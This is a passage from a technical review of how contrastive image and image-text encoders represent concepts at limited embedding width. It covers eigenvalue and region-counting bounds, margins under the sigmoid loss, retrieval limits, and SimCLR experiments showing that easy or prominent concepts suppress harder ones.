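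Minimizing the loss is a low-rank matrix approximation problem. Let *p*(*x*, *x′*) be the probability that a matched pair consists of *x* and *x′*, and let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of *x*. Let *A* be the matrix with one row and one column per possible input and entries $p(x,x')/\sqrt{p(x)\,p(x')}$, and let *F* be the matrix whose rows are $\sqrt{p(x)}\,f(x)$. Expanding $\lVert A-FF^\top\rVert^2$ gives the two terms of the loss plus a constant. Since *F* has only *d* columns, $FF^\top$ has rank at most *d*. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the best approximation of this rank keeps only the *d* largest eigenvalues of *A* and their eigenvectors. Each eigenvector that the embedding keeps lowers the loss by the square of its eigenvalue.

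For designed concepts, the eigenvalues are easy to work out. Suppose each example has a colour, a shape and a size, with two equally common values each. Matched pairs agree on colour 98% of the time, on shape 95% and on size 80%, independently of one another. The function that equals +1 for red and −1 for blue is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is the correlation of colour across matched pairs, 0.96. The eigenvalues for shape and size are 0.90 and 0.60. Products of these functions are also eigenvectors, and each product's eigenvalue is the product of the individual eigenvalues. The product of colour and shape, which equals +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for red circles and blue squares, has eigenvalue 0.864. A constant function has eigenvalue 1.

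An embedding of width three therefore encodes the constant, colour and shape, and a probe for size does no better than chance. A fourth dimension encodes the product of colour and shape, so size enters only at width five. This loss can thus suppress a concept even when the width exceeds the number of concepts, provided the encoder can compute any function. If the product were hard for the network to compute, it might encode size at a smaller width.

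In this theory, a component's strength is how reliably matched pairs share it. A concept that matched pairs always share has an eigenvalue of 1, regardless of how rare it is or how many pixels it occupies. HaoChen and colleagues use a single encoder, but the same algebra works for separate image and text encoders, with singular values in place of eigenvalues.

If matched pairs agree on all three concepts every time, all eight eigenvalues equal 1 and the theorem no longer determines which features the encoder stores. At width two, an encoder reaches the minimum loss of −2 whether it stores colour and shape, stores only colour and a constant, or spaces all eight combinations evenly around a circle of radius √2. The loss depends only on averages of squared similarities, which are the same for all three.

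### Three concepts on a circle

InfoNCE does distinguish between these arrangements. Two of them meet its requirement that embeddings have unit length. The square stores colour and shape at its four corners and drops size. The circle, which is the nonlinear packing from the first section, places the eight combinations at 45-degree intervals.

On the square, the similarity between two unrelated examples is 1 with probability ¼, 0 with probability ½ and −1 with probability ¼. On the circle, the similarities are the cosines of multiples of 45 degrees. With perfectly aligned matched pairs, the losses are

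$$L_{\text{square}}=-\frac1\tau+\log\frac{e^{1/\tau}+2+e^{-1/\tau}}{4}$$

$$L_{\text{circle}}=-\frac1\tau+\log\frac{e^{1/\tau}+2e^{0.707/\tau}+2+2e^{-0.707/\tau}+e^{-1/\tau}}{8}$$

At τ = 0.1, these come to log(1.0001/4) = −1.386 and log(1.1070/8) = −1.978, so the circle is better by 0.59 nats. At τ = 1, it is better by only 0.004 nats. The table also includes a three-dimensional embedding with the combinations at the corners of a cube.

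| Temperature | Square, width 2 (size dropped) | Circle, width 2 | Cube, width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.0975 | −0.0975 | −0.0983 |
| 1 | −0.7598 | −0.7641 | −0.8363 |
| 0.1 | −1.3862 | −1.9778 | −2.0756 |
| 0.01 | −1.3863 | −2.0794 | −2.0794 |

*Exact losses in nats for three independent two-valued concepts.*

The square and the circle both have an effective rank of 2, so their high-temperature expansions agree until the fourth power of 1/τ. At low temperature, the circle lowers the loss by the log 2 = 0.693 nats available from each extra concept, because it keeps all eight combinations distinct. At τ = 0.1, packing achieves 86% of the loss reduction that a third dimension would bring, compared with 6% at τ = 1.

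These figures compare only two arrangements, so they do not show that an evenly spaced circle is the best use of two dimensions or that a trained network would find it.

The loss on the circle also doesn't depend on the order of the combinations, but the accuracy of a linear probe does. In the first section's arrangement, neighbours differ in exactly one concept. Linear probes can classify colour and shape perfectly, but size with at most 75% accuracy, because a line can cut off only one of the two arcs of large objects. If large and small objects alternated around the circle, the best line would classify size correctly for only five of the eight combinations.

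When captions are unreliable, the order affects the loss. In the arrangement just described, changing an object's size moves it to a neighbouring point, where the similarity is 0.707. If captions give the wrong size in a fraction ε of pairs, the circle's loss rises by 0.293ε/τ and the square's stays the same. At τ = 0.1, the circle remains better until about 20% of captions are wrong. At τ = 1 the limit is 1.5%, because the circle's advantage is small even when all captions are correct. At τ = 0.01 it is 2.4%, because each error adds so much to the loss. Even an encoder trained at τ = 0.01 would not have to drop size, since it could move the large and small versions of each object closer together.

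### Linear probes need one dimension per concept

The failure of the third probe is unavoidable, and Uselis and colleagues prove this by counting regions. A linear probe for a two-valued concept divides the embedding space with a flat boundary, or hyperplane. If *k* probes are right about every combination, their *k* hyperplanes must cut the space into at least $2^k$ regions, one for each combination. But the number of regions that *k* hyperplanes can make in *d* dimensions is at most

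$$\sum_{r=0}^{d}\binom{k}{r}$$

In *d* dimensions, *k* hyperplanes can make at most $2^k$ regions when *d* = *k*, and fewer when *d* is smaller. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, one fewer than the eight combinations of three binary concepts.

The same formula limits how many combinations *k* probes can get entirely right in a space with fewer dimensions. For 100 two-valued concepts, the limit is 54% of the combinations in 50 dimensions and about three in ten million in 25 dimensions. A combination counts as wrong if any of its 100 readings is wrong, so each probe might still be quite accurate on its own.

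The number of values per concept does not change the bound. If a concept has ten values, we can keep only the examples with any two of them. The difference between the probe scores for those two values defines a hyperplane, so the earlier argument still applies. One dimension per concept is also enough, however many values the concept has. Let coordinate *i* equal the value $c_i$ of concept *i*, written as a whole number, and let the probe for value *j* compute $2jc_i-j^2$. This equals $c_i^2-(j-c_i)^2$, so the correct value always gets the highest score.

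The embedding needs more dimensions if each probe must give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent. The paper shows that the width must then be at least 1 + *k*(*n* − 1). For ten concepts with ten values each, this means 91 dimensions instead of 10.

Uselis and colleagues tested what training achieves by jointly optimizing the probes and the embeddings of the combinations, without a network. They varied the number of concepts from 1 to 10, the number of values from 2 to 96 and the width from 3 to 32, and recorded the smallest width at which probes reached 99% accuracy per concept. With cross-entropy loss, in which the values of a concept compete with one another, the required width was close to *k*. With binary cross-entropy, in which each value has its own yes-or-no decision, it was often around 2*k*. Requiring unit length added about one dimension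 in both cases.

The doubling arises because one dimension is not enough to separate each value of a concept from all the others when there are more than two. No single threshold can separate the middle of three points on a line from both of the others, so a yes-or-no decision works only for the two values at the ends. If the values lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions per concept, a straight line can separate each one from the rest. Concepts with only two values should not need the extra dimension.

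This experiment is less like CLIP than its losses suggest. Its labels named every concept separately, whereas a contrastive model learns only which caption belongs to which image. Each run also used at most 100,000 combinations. With 96 values per concept, that is enough to cover every combination of two concepts, but not of three or more. With three or more, the probes only had to be right on a sample of the combinations, and the proof does not strictly apply to a sample.

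Another theorem in the same paper concerns logistic probes for two-valued concepts, fitted by gradient descent and tested on combinations they were not trained on. Suppose that every training set containing just over half of the combinations produces probes that classify every combination correctly, and that the probabilities they assign are the same whichever training set is used. Then the embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the direction in which one concept changes must be perpendicular to the direction for every other. Perpendicular directions cannot outnumber dimensions, so an embedding that uses superposition to represent more concepts than it has dimensions cannot meet these conditions.

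### Why sparse data escape the bound

The region count assumes that every combination of concepts occurs. It doesn't rule out the first section's example of three arrows in the plane, because those three concepts are never all active at once. That leaves seven combinations, exactly as many as the regions that three lines can make, and linear probes recover every concept perfectly.

In sparse data, most combinations of concepts are missing. Twenty concepts that are each present or absent have 1,048,576 possible combinations, but only 211 of these have at most two concepts present. The region count then no longer rules out a narrow embedding, but such an embedding may still fail because the hyperplanes must produce the right regions, not just enough of them.

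With one active concept at a time, two dimensions suffice for any number of concepts, because a straight line can separate each concept from the rest if they are spaced evenly around a circle. However, the margin shrinks as the number of concepts grows. Reading the embedding along the active concept's direction gives 1, and reading it along a neighbouring direction gives cos(360°/*k*). The difference is 0.049 for 20 concepts but only 0.00002 for 1,000, so small that even slight noise would exceed it. The width that sparse concepts need in practice therefore depends on the required margin as well as on *s* and *k*.

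### How many pairs fit at a given margin

The analysis of the sigmoid loss by Bangachev and colleagues shows the role of the margin most clearly. They describe an arrangement of *N* image-caption pairs by a margin *m* and a relative bias *b*. Every matched pair has a similarity of at least *b* + *m*, and every mismatched pair has a similarity of at most *b* − *m*. For the eight points on the circle, *m* = 0.146 and *b* = 0.854.

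The largest possible *N* grows exponentially with the width. For large *d*, and with α = (1 + *b* − 3*m*)/(1 + *b* + *m*), it lies between

$$(1-\alpha^2)^{-d/2}\quad\text{and}\quad(1-\alpha)^{-d/2}$$

apart from factors that grow more slowly. The lower bound comes from spherical codes, which are sets of unit vectors with no two more similar than a fixed limit.

An experiment with *k* two-valued concepts has $2^k$ combinations to keep apart, so if the capacity for pairs grows exponentially with dimension, the capacity for concepts grows only linearly. At *m* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, the formulas give between 0.37 and 0.73 concepts per dimension, so keeping all combinations apart at this margin would take more dimensions than making every concept readable by a linear probe. At *m* = 0.01, the capacity is between 1.84 and 2.33 concepts per dimension.

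The smaller margin is more realistic. Bangachev and colleagues tested eight SigLIP models on ImageNet and found that half the gap between the similarity that 95% of matched pairs exceed and the similarity that 95% of mismatched pairs stay below was 0.010 to 0.014. At such margins, nonlinear packing could roughly double the number of concepts whose combinations stay distinct, if captions reliably mentioned all of them. This estimate of doubling is an inference, since the paper does not study designed concepts.

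Wider embeddings were associated with larger margins across the eight models, with a correlation of 0.95 between width and a margin computed from mean similarities. But there were only three widths (768, 1,024 and 1,152), and the models with wider embeddings also had bigger networks, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of width.

### Subsets of documents

A search engine needs more than distinct embeddings, because a query may have several right answers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked what width allows every subset of *q* out of *N* documents to be the top results for some query. They use unit vectors and require each relevant document to score at least 2γ more than every irrelevant one. Their theorem states

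$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{N}{q}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof first shows that the queries for different subsets are at least 2γ apart. Take two subsets with queries *u* and *u′*, a document *v* that belongs only to the first, and a document *v′* that belongs only to the second. Then *u*·(*v* − *v′*) and *u′*·(*v′* − *v*) are both at least 2γ, and adding them gives (*u* − *u′*)·(*v* − *v′*) ≥ 4γ. Since *v* and *v′* are unit vectors, they are at most 2 apart, so *u* and *u′* must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ queries.

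With a score gap of 0.2, retrieving every pair from 100 documents requires at least 4 dimensions, and retrieving every pair from a million requires at least 12. Retrieving every subset of 1,000 from a million requires at least 3,296. The theorem also applies to sparse concepts if the concept directions are treated as documents and an image embedding as the query. It then gives a lower bound on the number of dimensions needed to rank any *s* active concepts above all the others.

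In the paper's experiment, Weller and colleagues gave every document and query its own vector, trained these vectors with InfoNCE on all pairs of documents at once, and added documents until training no longer solved every query. For 100 documents they needed a width of more than 18, although the theorem requires only 4. A cubic curve closely fitted the number of documents at which training failed for each width. Extrapolated to the widths of real models, the curve predicts failure at about 500,000 documents for width 512 and 250 million for width 4,096, but the experiment covered only much smaller sizes.

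The paper concludes that no real embedding model can succeed where these freely trained vectors fail. That is too strong, because four dimensions are enough for every pair among any number of documents if the gap may be tiny. Give document *t* an angle θ and the unit vector

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta)$$

For two documents at angles *a* and *b*, the expression −(1 − cos(θ − *a*))(1 − cos(θ − *b*)) is zero at *a* and *b* and negative everywhere else. Expanding it gives a constant plus a weighted sum of the four coordinates, so the weights, scaled to length one, form a query that ranks these two documents above all others. For 100 evenly spaced documents, the gap between the second and third results' scores can be as small as 0.0000013. The experiment therefore measured what gradient descent on InfoNCE can find, which is not a limit on what the vectors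 can represent.

### Comparisons between distances

In *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) studied triplets, which are statements that one item is closer to a second than to a third. An embedding's accuracy is the share of triplets it satisfies, and random points on a line average 50%. They prove that for any *D* of at least 240, some sets of triplets can be fully satisfied in *D* dimensions, but every embedding with fewer than a certain fraction of *D* dimensions satisfies barely more than half of them.

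The proof uses random triplets. Their number is proportional to *D* times *N* for *N* items, and a coin flip determines the outcome of each. When *N* is large compared with *D*², these comparisons are so sparse that, with a probability of roughly one half or more, they do not contradict one another and an embedding in *D* dimensions satisfies them all. But an embedding of width *d* has only about *d* times *N* adjustable numbers. If *d* is much smaller than *D*, there are far more coin flips than adjustable numbers, and by a standard result of learning theory no setting of the numbers can match many more than half of the flips. The argument caps the accuracy at ½ + ε when *d* is below a constant times ε²*D*.

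Arvanitakis and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why text encoders lose little when one removes half their dimensions at random but degrade quickly after about 90% are gone. Designed concepts behave differently from coin flips, though, because the same few properties determine all the comparisons. Suppose closeness means sharing more of *k* independent two-valued concepts, and an encoder simply drops all but *d* of them. For large *k*, and ignoring ties, the share of correct triplets is

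$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{d/k}$$

Dropping half the concepts leaves 75% of the triplets correct, and dropping 90% leaves 60%. Accuracy declines gradually rather than collapsing at some fraction of *k*.

The same paper also shows that if the Unique Games Conjecture (an unproved but widely used assumption in complexity theory) is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 50% accuracy on every nearly satisfiable set of triplets, however many dimensions it uses. Low accuracy on triplets may therefore reflect a hard search problem even when the embedding has enough dimensions.

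### A narrow classifier needs a nonlinear encoder

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out what form the best narrow encoder takes for supervised classifiers, which none of these bounds determines. In their model, continuous hidden variables *z* determine the probabilities of the class labels through a softmax of *W*\**z*, where *W*\* is a fixed matrix. The network receives a scrambled version of *z*, computes an embedding *h*(*z*) of width *d*, and predicts the label with a linear readout followed by a softmax. Let *k′* be the rank of *W*\* after subtracting the mean of its rows, which is the number of independent directions in *z* that affect the label.

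If *d* is at least *k′*, every optimal encoder is linear in *z*, apart from a part that the readout ignores. If *d* is smaller, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. The proof supposes that some linear encoder *h*(*z*) = *Az* is optimal and derives a contradiction:

1. With fewer than *k′* dimensions, *A* must send some line of different *z* values to the same embedding, zero. The model predicts equal probabilities for all classes along this line, but the true probabilities vary.
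2. An optimal encoder cannot improve its loss by changing the embedding near any single point. Along the line, this means that the average of the readout vectors, weighted by the true class probabilities, must stay constant.
3. The true probabilities are proportional to exponentials that grow at different rates along the line, and such exponentials are linearly independent. The average can stay constant only if all classes have the same readout vector.
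4. The model would then predict equal probabilities for every input. A small linear correction towards the true probabilities does better, so the original encoder was not optimal.

Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with *k′* = 8 and widths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They compared a linear encoder with a small nonlinear network, using three distributions of hidden variables and ten random seeds for each. Below width 8, the nonlinear network matched the true label probabilities better than the linear encoder in every setting. At width 8 and above, both matched them almost perfectly.

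Applying this result to contrastive models is a plausible inference. CLIP's loss is also a softmax over dot products, with caption embeddings as the readout vectors, so its similarity matrix has rank at most *d*. The theorem does not cover unit-length embeddings or a readout that is itself a network, and it does not establish which nonlinear encoder is best.

The paper also describes a case in which the best encoder is still linear even though hidden variables outnumber dimensions. If the labels depend on many sparse variables only through *k′* weighted sums, and *d* is at least *k′*, the encoder learns those sums up to a linear transformation. If at most *s* variables are active and every set of 2*s* columns of the matrix of weights is linearly independent, different sparse inputs always produce different sums, so a sparse search can recover every variable.

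In the experiment on this case, a sparse decoder that knew the directions recovered the variables almost perfectly. An ordinary linear decoder explained only a share of their variance equal to the number of sums divided by the number of variables. A dictionary learned without labels reached a matched correlation of about 0.86 with one active variable and did much worse when more were active. The experiment does not show that a network would create superposition to save space, because the superposition here came from the labels, which depended on overlapping sums.

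### Why the bounds do not contradict one another

Some of these results allow exponentially many items in *d* dimensions and others allow only *d*. They are compatible because they place different requirements on the embedding. An example with ten two-valued concepts, all 1,024 combinations present, and unit-length embeddings shows how much these requirements differ.

| What the embedding must allow | Width needed |
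|---|---|
| Every combination has its own point | 2 |
| For any two combinations, some query ranks them on top | 4 |
| The same, with a score gap of 0.2 | at least 6, by the bound of Weller and colleagues |
| A linear probe reads each of the ten concepts | 10, by the bound of Uselis and colleagues |
| A linear probe reads any division of the combinations into two groups | 1,023 |

The last row holds because hyperplanes can separate every possible division of *N* points into two groups only if the space has at least *N* − 1 dimensions. Placing the points at the vertices of a simplex achieves this with exactly *N* − 1.

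The main guarantee of HaoChen and colleagues belongs with that last row. Under it, linear probes are accurate if the width is more than twice the number of clusters of inputs that matched pairs connect. When captions are perfect, every combination of concepts is its own cluster, so the guarantee for ten concepts applies only above width 2,048. The threshold is this high because the guarantee covers any classes that could be built from the clusters, including the product of all ten concepts. The ten concepts alone can be read with far fewer dimensions.

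In this example, an eight-dimensional embedding could therefore match every image to its caption, but linear probes could not correctly classify all ten concepts in every combination. Perfect retrieval would show that the embedding had lost no concept, so the probe errors would suggest that it packs the concepts nonlinearly.

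## Training experiments: which concepts contrastive models drop

The calculations so far show how much representing a concept lowers the loss, but not whether a network will learn it before training ends. Most experiments on this question train image encoders without captions. They typically use SimCLR, which alters each photograph twice, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and applies InfoNCE with the two altered copies as the matched pair. Applying their results to image-text models is an inference that treats the caption as the second copy.

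In SimCLR, the encoder, usually a convolutional ResNet, outputs a wide vector, and a small network called the projection head maps it to a narrower one. The loss compares these narrower vectors. Researchers normally discard the head after training and probe the encoder's output.

### Unused dimensions in SimCLR

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a two-layer projection head and an output width of 128. Some of the 128 values in the spectrum of the validation images' embeddings had dropped to zero, so pushing mismatched images apart had not been enough to fill the available dimensions. But ImageNet has no designed concepts, so the spectrum doesn't show which properties, if any, the embeddings lacked.

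To explain the collapse, they analysed linear networks trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They used a version of the InfoNCE loss that compares embeddings by squared distance and does not rescale them to length one. They derived two separate causes.

**Strong augmentation.** Let the network be a single matrix *W*, so that the embedding of an input *x* is *Wx*, and let the augmentation (the random alteration of the image) add noise to *x*. Then *W* changes according to

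$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures how much different images differ in each direction, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ measures how much the two copies of one image differ. Both are weighted by the softmax probabilities in the loss. If the copies differ more along some direction than different images do, *X* has a negative eigenvalue. Treating *X* as constant gives *W*(*t*) = *W*(0)$e^{Xt}$, so the weights shrink exponentially in that direction. If $\hat\Sigma_0$ is 1 and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is 1.5 along that direction, the weights fall to 0.7% of their initial size by *t* = 10.

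Jing and colleagues simulated 16-dimensional inputs and added noise to eight of the dimensions. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of *W* vanished. Captions that are often wrong about a concept should have a similar effect in an image-text model. The spectral loss also discards the concepts that matched pairs share least reliably, but only when the width is too small.

**Stacked layers.** The other cause operates even when augmentation is weak. Let the network have two matrices, so that the embedding is $W_2W_1x$.

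1. Gradient descent keeps $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ constant while both matrices grow, so this difference becomes negligible relative to their size.
2. The output directions of the first layer therefore line up with the input directions of the second, provided the singular values are distinct.
3. Each pair of aligned singular values then evolves separately. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the values for one direction *v*, σ₁ grows at the rate σ₁σ₂²(*v*ᵀ*Xv*), and σ₂ at the same rate with the two exchanged.

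A direction that starts stronger therefore grows disproportionately faster. Suppose *v*ᵀ*Xv* = 1 for two directions, and σ₁ and σ₂ both start at 0.2 for one and 0.1 for the other. The full network initially multiplies inputs by 0.04 along the stronger direction and 0.01 along the weaker. By *t* = 12, these factors are 1.0 and 0.013, so their ratio has risen from 4 to 76. In a single-layer network with the same *X*, the ratio would stay at 4.

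In the simulations, adding layers increased the collapse, and adding nonlinearities between the layers barely changed it. The derivation shows only that weak directions grow slowly, not that their variance reaches zero, so a probe might still recover concepts from them. *X* also changes during real training. Once the strong directions separate most examples, the gradient shrinks for the weak directions too, so they may never catch up.

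### What the projection head protects

The same work shows that the amount of collapse depends on where one measures it. When Jing and colleagues removed the projection head, so that the loss compared the 2,048-wide encoder outputs directly, these outputs collapsed. With a head in place, they did not. Linear probes for the ImageNet classes showed how much this matters:

| Projection head | Probe accuracy on the encoder's output |
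|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| One layer, restricted to rotations | 52.2% |
| One layer, trained freely | 61.1% |
| One layer, fixed to pass on only some coordinates | 62.7% |
| Two layers, nonlinear | 66.5% |

A rotation cannot discard anything, and it hardly helped. The fixed head in the fourth row sends one block of coordinates to the loss and ignores the others, yet it did slightly better than the freely trained layer. Probes restricted to the block that the loss compared reached only 47.9%, so the remaining coordinates held useful information even though the loss never acted on them directly. They could hold this information because the encoder's skip connections carry earlier features straight to the output. Choosing a new random set of coordinates at every step reduced accuracy to 43.0%. The linear theory fits these results but, as Jing and colleagues acknowledge, does not explain why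 a nonlinear head works best.

CLIP's embedding is the output of its final linear map, which corresponds to the output of SimCLR's projection head. CLIP users therefore work with the layer where SimCLR's dimensions collapsed, so probes on SimCLR encoders may overstate how much concept information CLIP embeddings retain. A study with designed concepts could test this by probing CLIP before and after the final map.

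### Easy concepts suppress harder ones

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) ran early controlled tests of feature suppression in contrastive learning. They built three datasets in which two kinds of content compete.

For the first dataset, they pasted copies of a handwritten digit at nine fixed positions on each ImageNet photograph and varied the number of distinct digit images in the training set. Adding more digit images made little difference to a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels. With SimCLR, it improved probes for the digit but made probes for the photographed object much worse. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head had almost no effect on this trade-off.

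For the second, they placed two digits on a 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One digit always measured 20 × 20 pixels, and the other ranged from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80. They trained a ResNet-18 and then trained probes on canvases with a single digit. The table gives the accuracy for the fixed-size digit.

| Side of the other digit, in pixels | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
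| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of τ = 0.2, the encoder retained almost no information about the smaller digit by the time the larger one had nine times its area. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 delayed this but did not prevent it. Accuracy for the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout.

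Adding more objects reduced accuracy much less. With digits of equal size, accuracy was 98.9% whether the training canvases held one digit or eight, and 96.4% with sixteen randomly placed digits, many of which overlapped. Differences in prominence therefore seem to matter more than crowding. However, each test canvas held only one digit, so the encoder had evidently learned to recognize digits, but its embedding of a canvas with sixteen may not have kept them all.

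The third dataset added channels of random bits to each image. Every pixel in an image had the same bits, and augmentation left them unchanged, so they identified matched pairs perfectly. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, a few bits sharply reduced probe accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the photograph completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size, or adding a memory of earlier negatives, did not prevent this. Lowering the temperature helped slightly but reduced accuracy without added bits. The bits had far less effect on a variational autoencoder, which must reconstruct its input.

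Batch size limits how much each additional concept can lower the loss. In a batch of 1,024, the averaged form of InfoNCE cannot fall below −log 1,024, or −6.93 nats. At a low temperature, an encoder that stores only five random bits achieves half of the maximum reduction, and one that stores ten achieves about 92%. With 15 bits the figure is more than 99%, because only about 3% of images share their bits with another image in the batch. Chen and colleagues note that each additional bit requires doubling the batch, so 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion examples. An image-text dataset would have the same problem if, for example, a serial number appeared in both the image and the caption.

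### Colour, shape and texture

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) used designed concepts in the sense of the first section. Each image in their main dataset, Trifeature, has one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures, with 100 images for each of the 1,000 combinations. They trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR but without colour augmentations, which would have made colour unreliable.

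At high temperatures, linear probes read colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature made shape and texture easier to read and colour harder. Colour was the easy concept, since probes could read it quite accurately even from an untrained network. Texture was always easier to read than shape.

In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches. They also trained on images that combined a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit in an extra channel.

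| Concept | SimCLR | MoCo-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (Trifeature) | 100% | 100% |
| Texture (Trifeature) | 92% | 99% |
| Shape (Trifeature) | 44% | 85% |
| Digit in the extra channel | 99% | 98% |
| Photograph | 10% (chance) | 77% |

Suppression was much weaker with MoCo-v2, but this comparison does not show why. The two methods differ in how they supply negatives, and researchers often run them at different temperatures. Robinson and colleagues, for example, used 0.5 for SimCLR and 0.1 for MoCo-v2 in their classification experiments.

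Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder can fully minimize the InfoNCE loss and still ignore a concept. Suppose each concept is continuous and spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. An encoder that outputs only colour and one that outputs only shape both reach the lowest possible loss, because matched pairs coincide and the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. The proof requires that one concept can fill the whole embedding sphere. Colours and shapes with ten values each cannot do that, and storing another such concept normally lowers the loss. The proof alone therefore does not explain why models drop shape in Trifeature, and slow learning may explain it better.

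Another of their theorems helps explain why colour got worse at low temperatures. If all negatives have the same colour as the image, every minimizer of the loss makes the embedding independent of colour. At a low temperature, the loss mostly pushes the image away from its hardest negatives, and once the network has learned colour, these are mostly images of the same colour. Robinson and colleagues tested this by keeping the temperature fixed and sampling harder negatives. Shape and texture again improved while colour got worse, which supports the explanation.

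Their remedy was to make the training task harder by subtracting 0.1 from the similarity of the matched pair and adding 0.1 to each mismatched similarity. They averaged the resulting loss with the ordinary one. Probes improved for all three concepts at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, so the original encoders had enough dimensions to store all three better. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a series of encoders, each time drawing an image's negatives only from images that the earlier encoders had placed in the same cluster, and concatenated all the embeddings. Applied to CLIP, this method raised the average score on a benchmark of details such as orientation and number from 20.0% to 32.6%. The concatenated embedding was also wider, which may account for part of the gain.

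Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders with different settings and found that those with lower InfoNCE loss did better on colour probes but worse on shape and texture probes. However, they computed every loss at τ = 0.5, which favours encoders trained near that temperature, so the correlation may partly reflect the effect of temperature.

### Width and the preference for small weights

None of these experiments systematically varied the embedding's width. Chen and colleagues used 64 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 128 for ImageNet because larger widths made little difference to accuracy on the ordinary datasets. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) connected width to suppression with a theorem and experiments.

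Xue and colleagues proved a theorem about a linear encoder trained with the spectral contrastive loss. Each of the *k* concepts has its own direction in the input, and augmentation changes only the noise. Matched pairs therefore always agree on every concept, and when the width *d* is at most *k*, the loss alone does not determine which concepts the encoder keeps. With high probability, some minimizers of the loss store a given concept, but the minimizer with the smallest weights stores it only if the concept's variance is among the *d* largest. The candidates are the *k* concepts and a constant, so storing them all takes *k* + 1 dimensions.

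A bias toward small weights favours high-variance concepts, because the encoder must amplify a weak input to store it at full strength. A concept with variance 0.81 adds 1/0.81 = 1.2 to the sum of squared weights. If the same concept were present in only a tenth of the examples, its variance would be 0.081 and it would add 12. The spectral loss by itself does not depend on how rare or faint a reliable concept is, but a bias toward small weights puts rare and faint concepts at a disadvantage.

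No one has proved that gradient descent has this bias, but Xue and colleagues' simulations, with 2,000-dimensional inputs and width *k*, matched the theorem. When they raised the variance of a competing concept above that of the class concept, the encoder stopped storing the class.

They then trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR photographs with added random bits (two for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100) and scaled the number of filters in every layer. The encoder outputs had 32, 512 or 1,024 dimensions.

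| Output width | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | CIFAR-100, broad classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 34.4% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 23.5% |
| 512 | 72.0% | 96.8% | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| 1,024 | 76.7% | 97.7% | 38.5% | 57.4% |

These networks grew in every layer, so the gains are not due to output width alone. In a better-controlled run on CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues widened only the last block, from 32 to 512, which raised ten-class accuracy from 34.4% to 58.1%. That is about 63% of the gain from widening the whole network. This still added parameters as well as output dimensions. A wider network would probably also do better on photographs without random bits, so the gains do not measure relief from suppression alone.

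On handwritten digits with random bits, wider embeddings again reduced suppression, and adding bits increased it. With 15 bits, extra width no longer solved the problem. A further theorem covers a similar case, in which every training image has its own irrelevant feature, and augmentation preserves that feature but disturbs the class feature. The smallest-weight solution then drops the class feature at any width. The remedy is to change the pairs, for example by using augmentation that disturbs the irrelevant feature.

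Labels can also make a model drop concepts. Supervised contrastive training counts any two images of the same class as a match, so dropping whatever varies within a class lowers the loss. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 and probed it for the 100 finer ones. Probe accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, so the network first learned the finer distinctions and later discarded them. Adding the ordinary contrastive loss raised the final accuracy from 26.1% to 41.4%. Captions that name only a broad class may have the same effect in an image-text model. Probing only at the end of training would not show that the encoder had once represented the finer concepts.

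### The conflict over temperature

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a higher temperature made the encoder drop the small digit sooner, and in Trifeature it favoured the easiest concept. Wang and Liu's embeddings also became less evenly spread at higher temperatures. These results fit the high-temperature expansion, in which the reward for effective rank shrinks with the square of the temperature. One figure in Chen and colleagues' work also shows embeddings spreading out as the temperature falls, although a sentence in the accompanying text implies the opposite.

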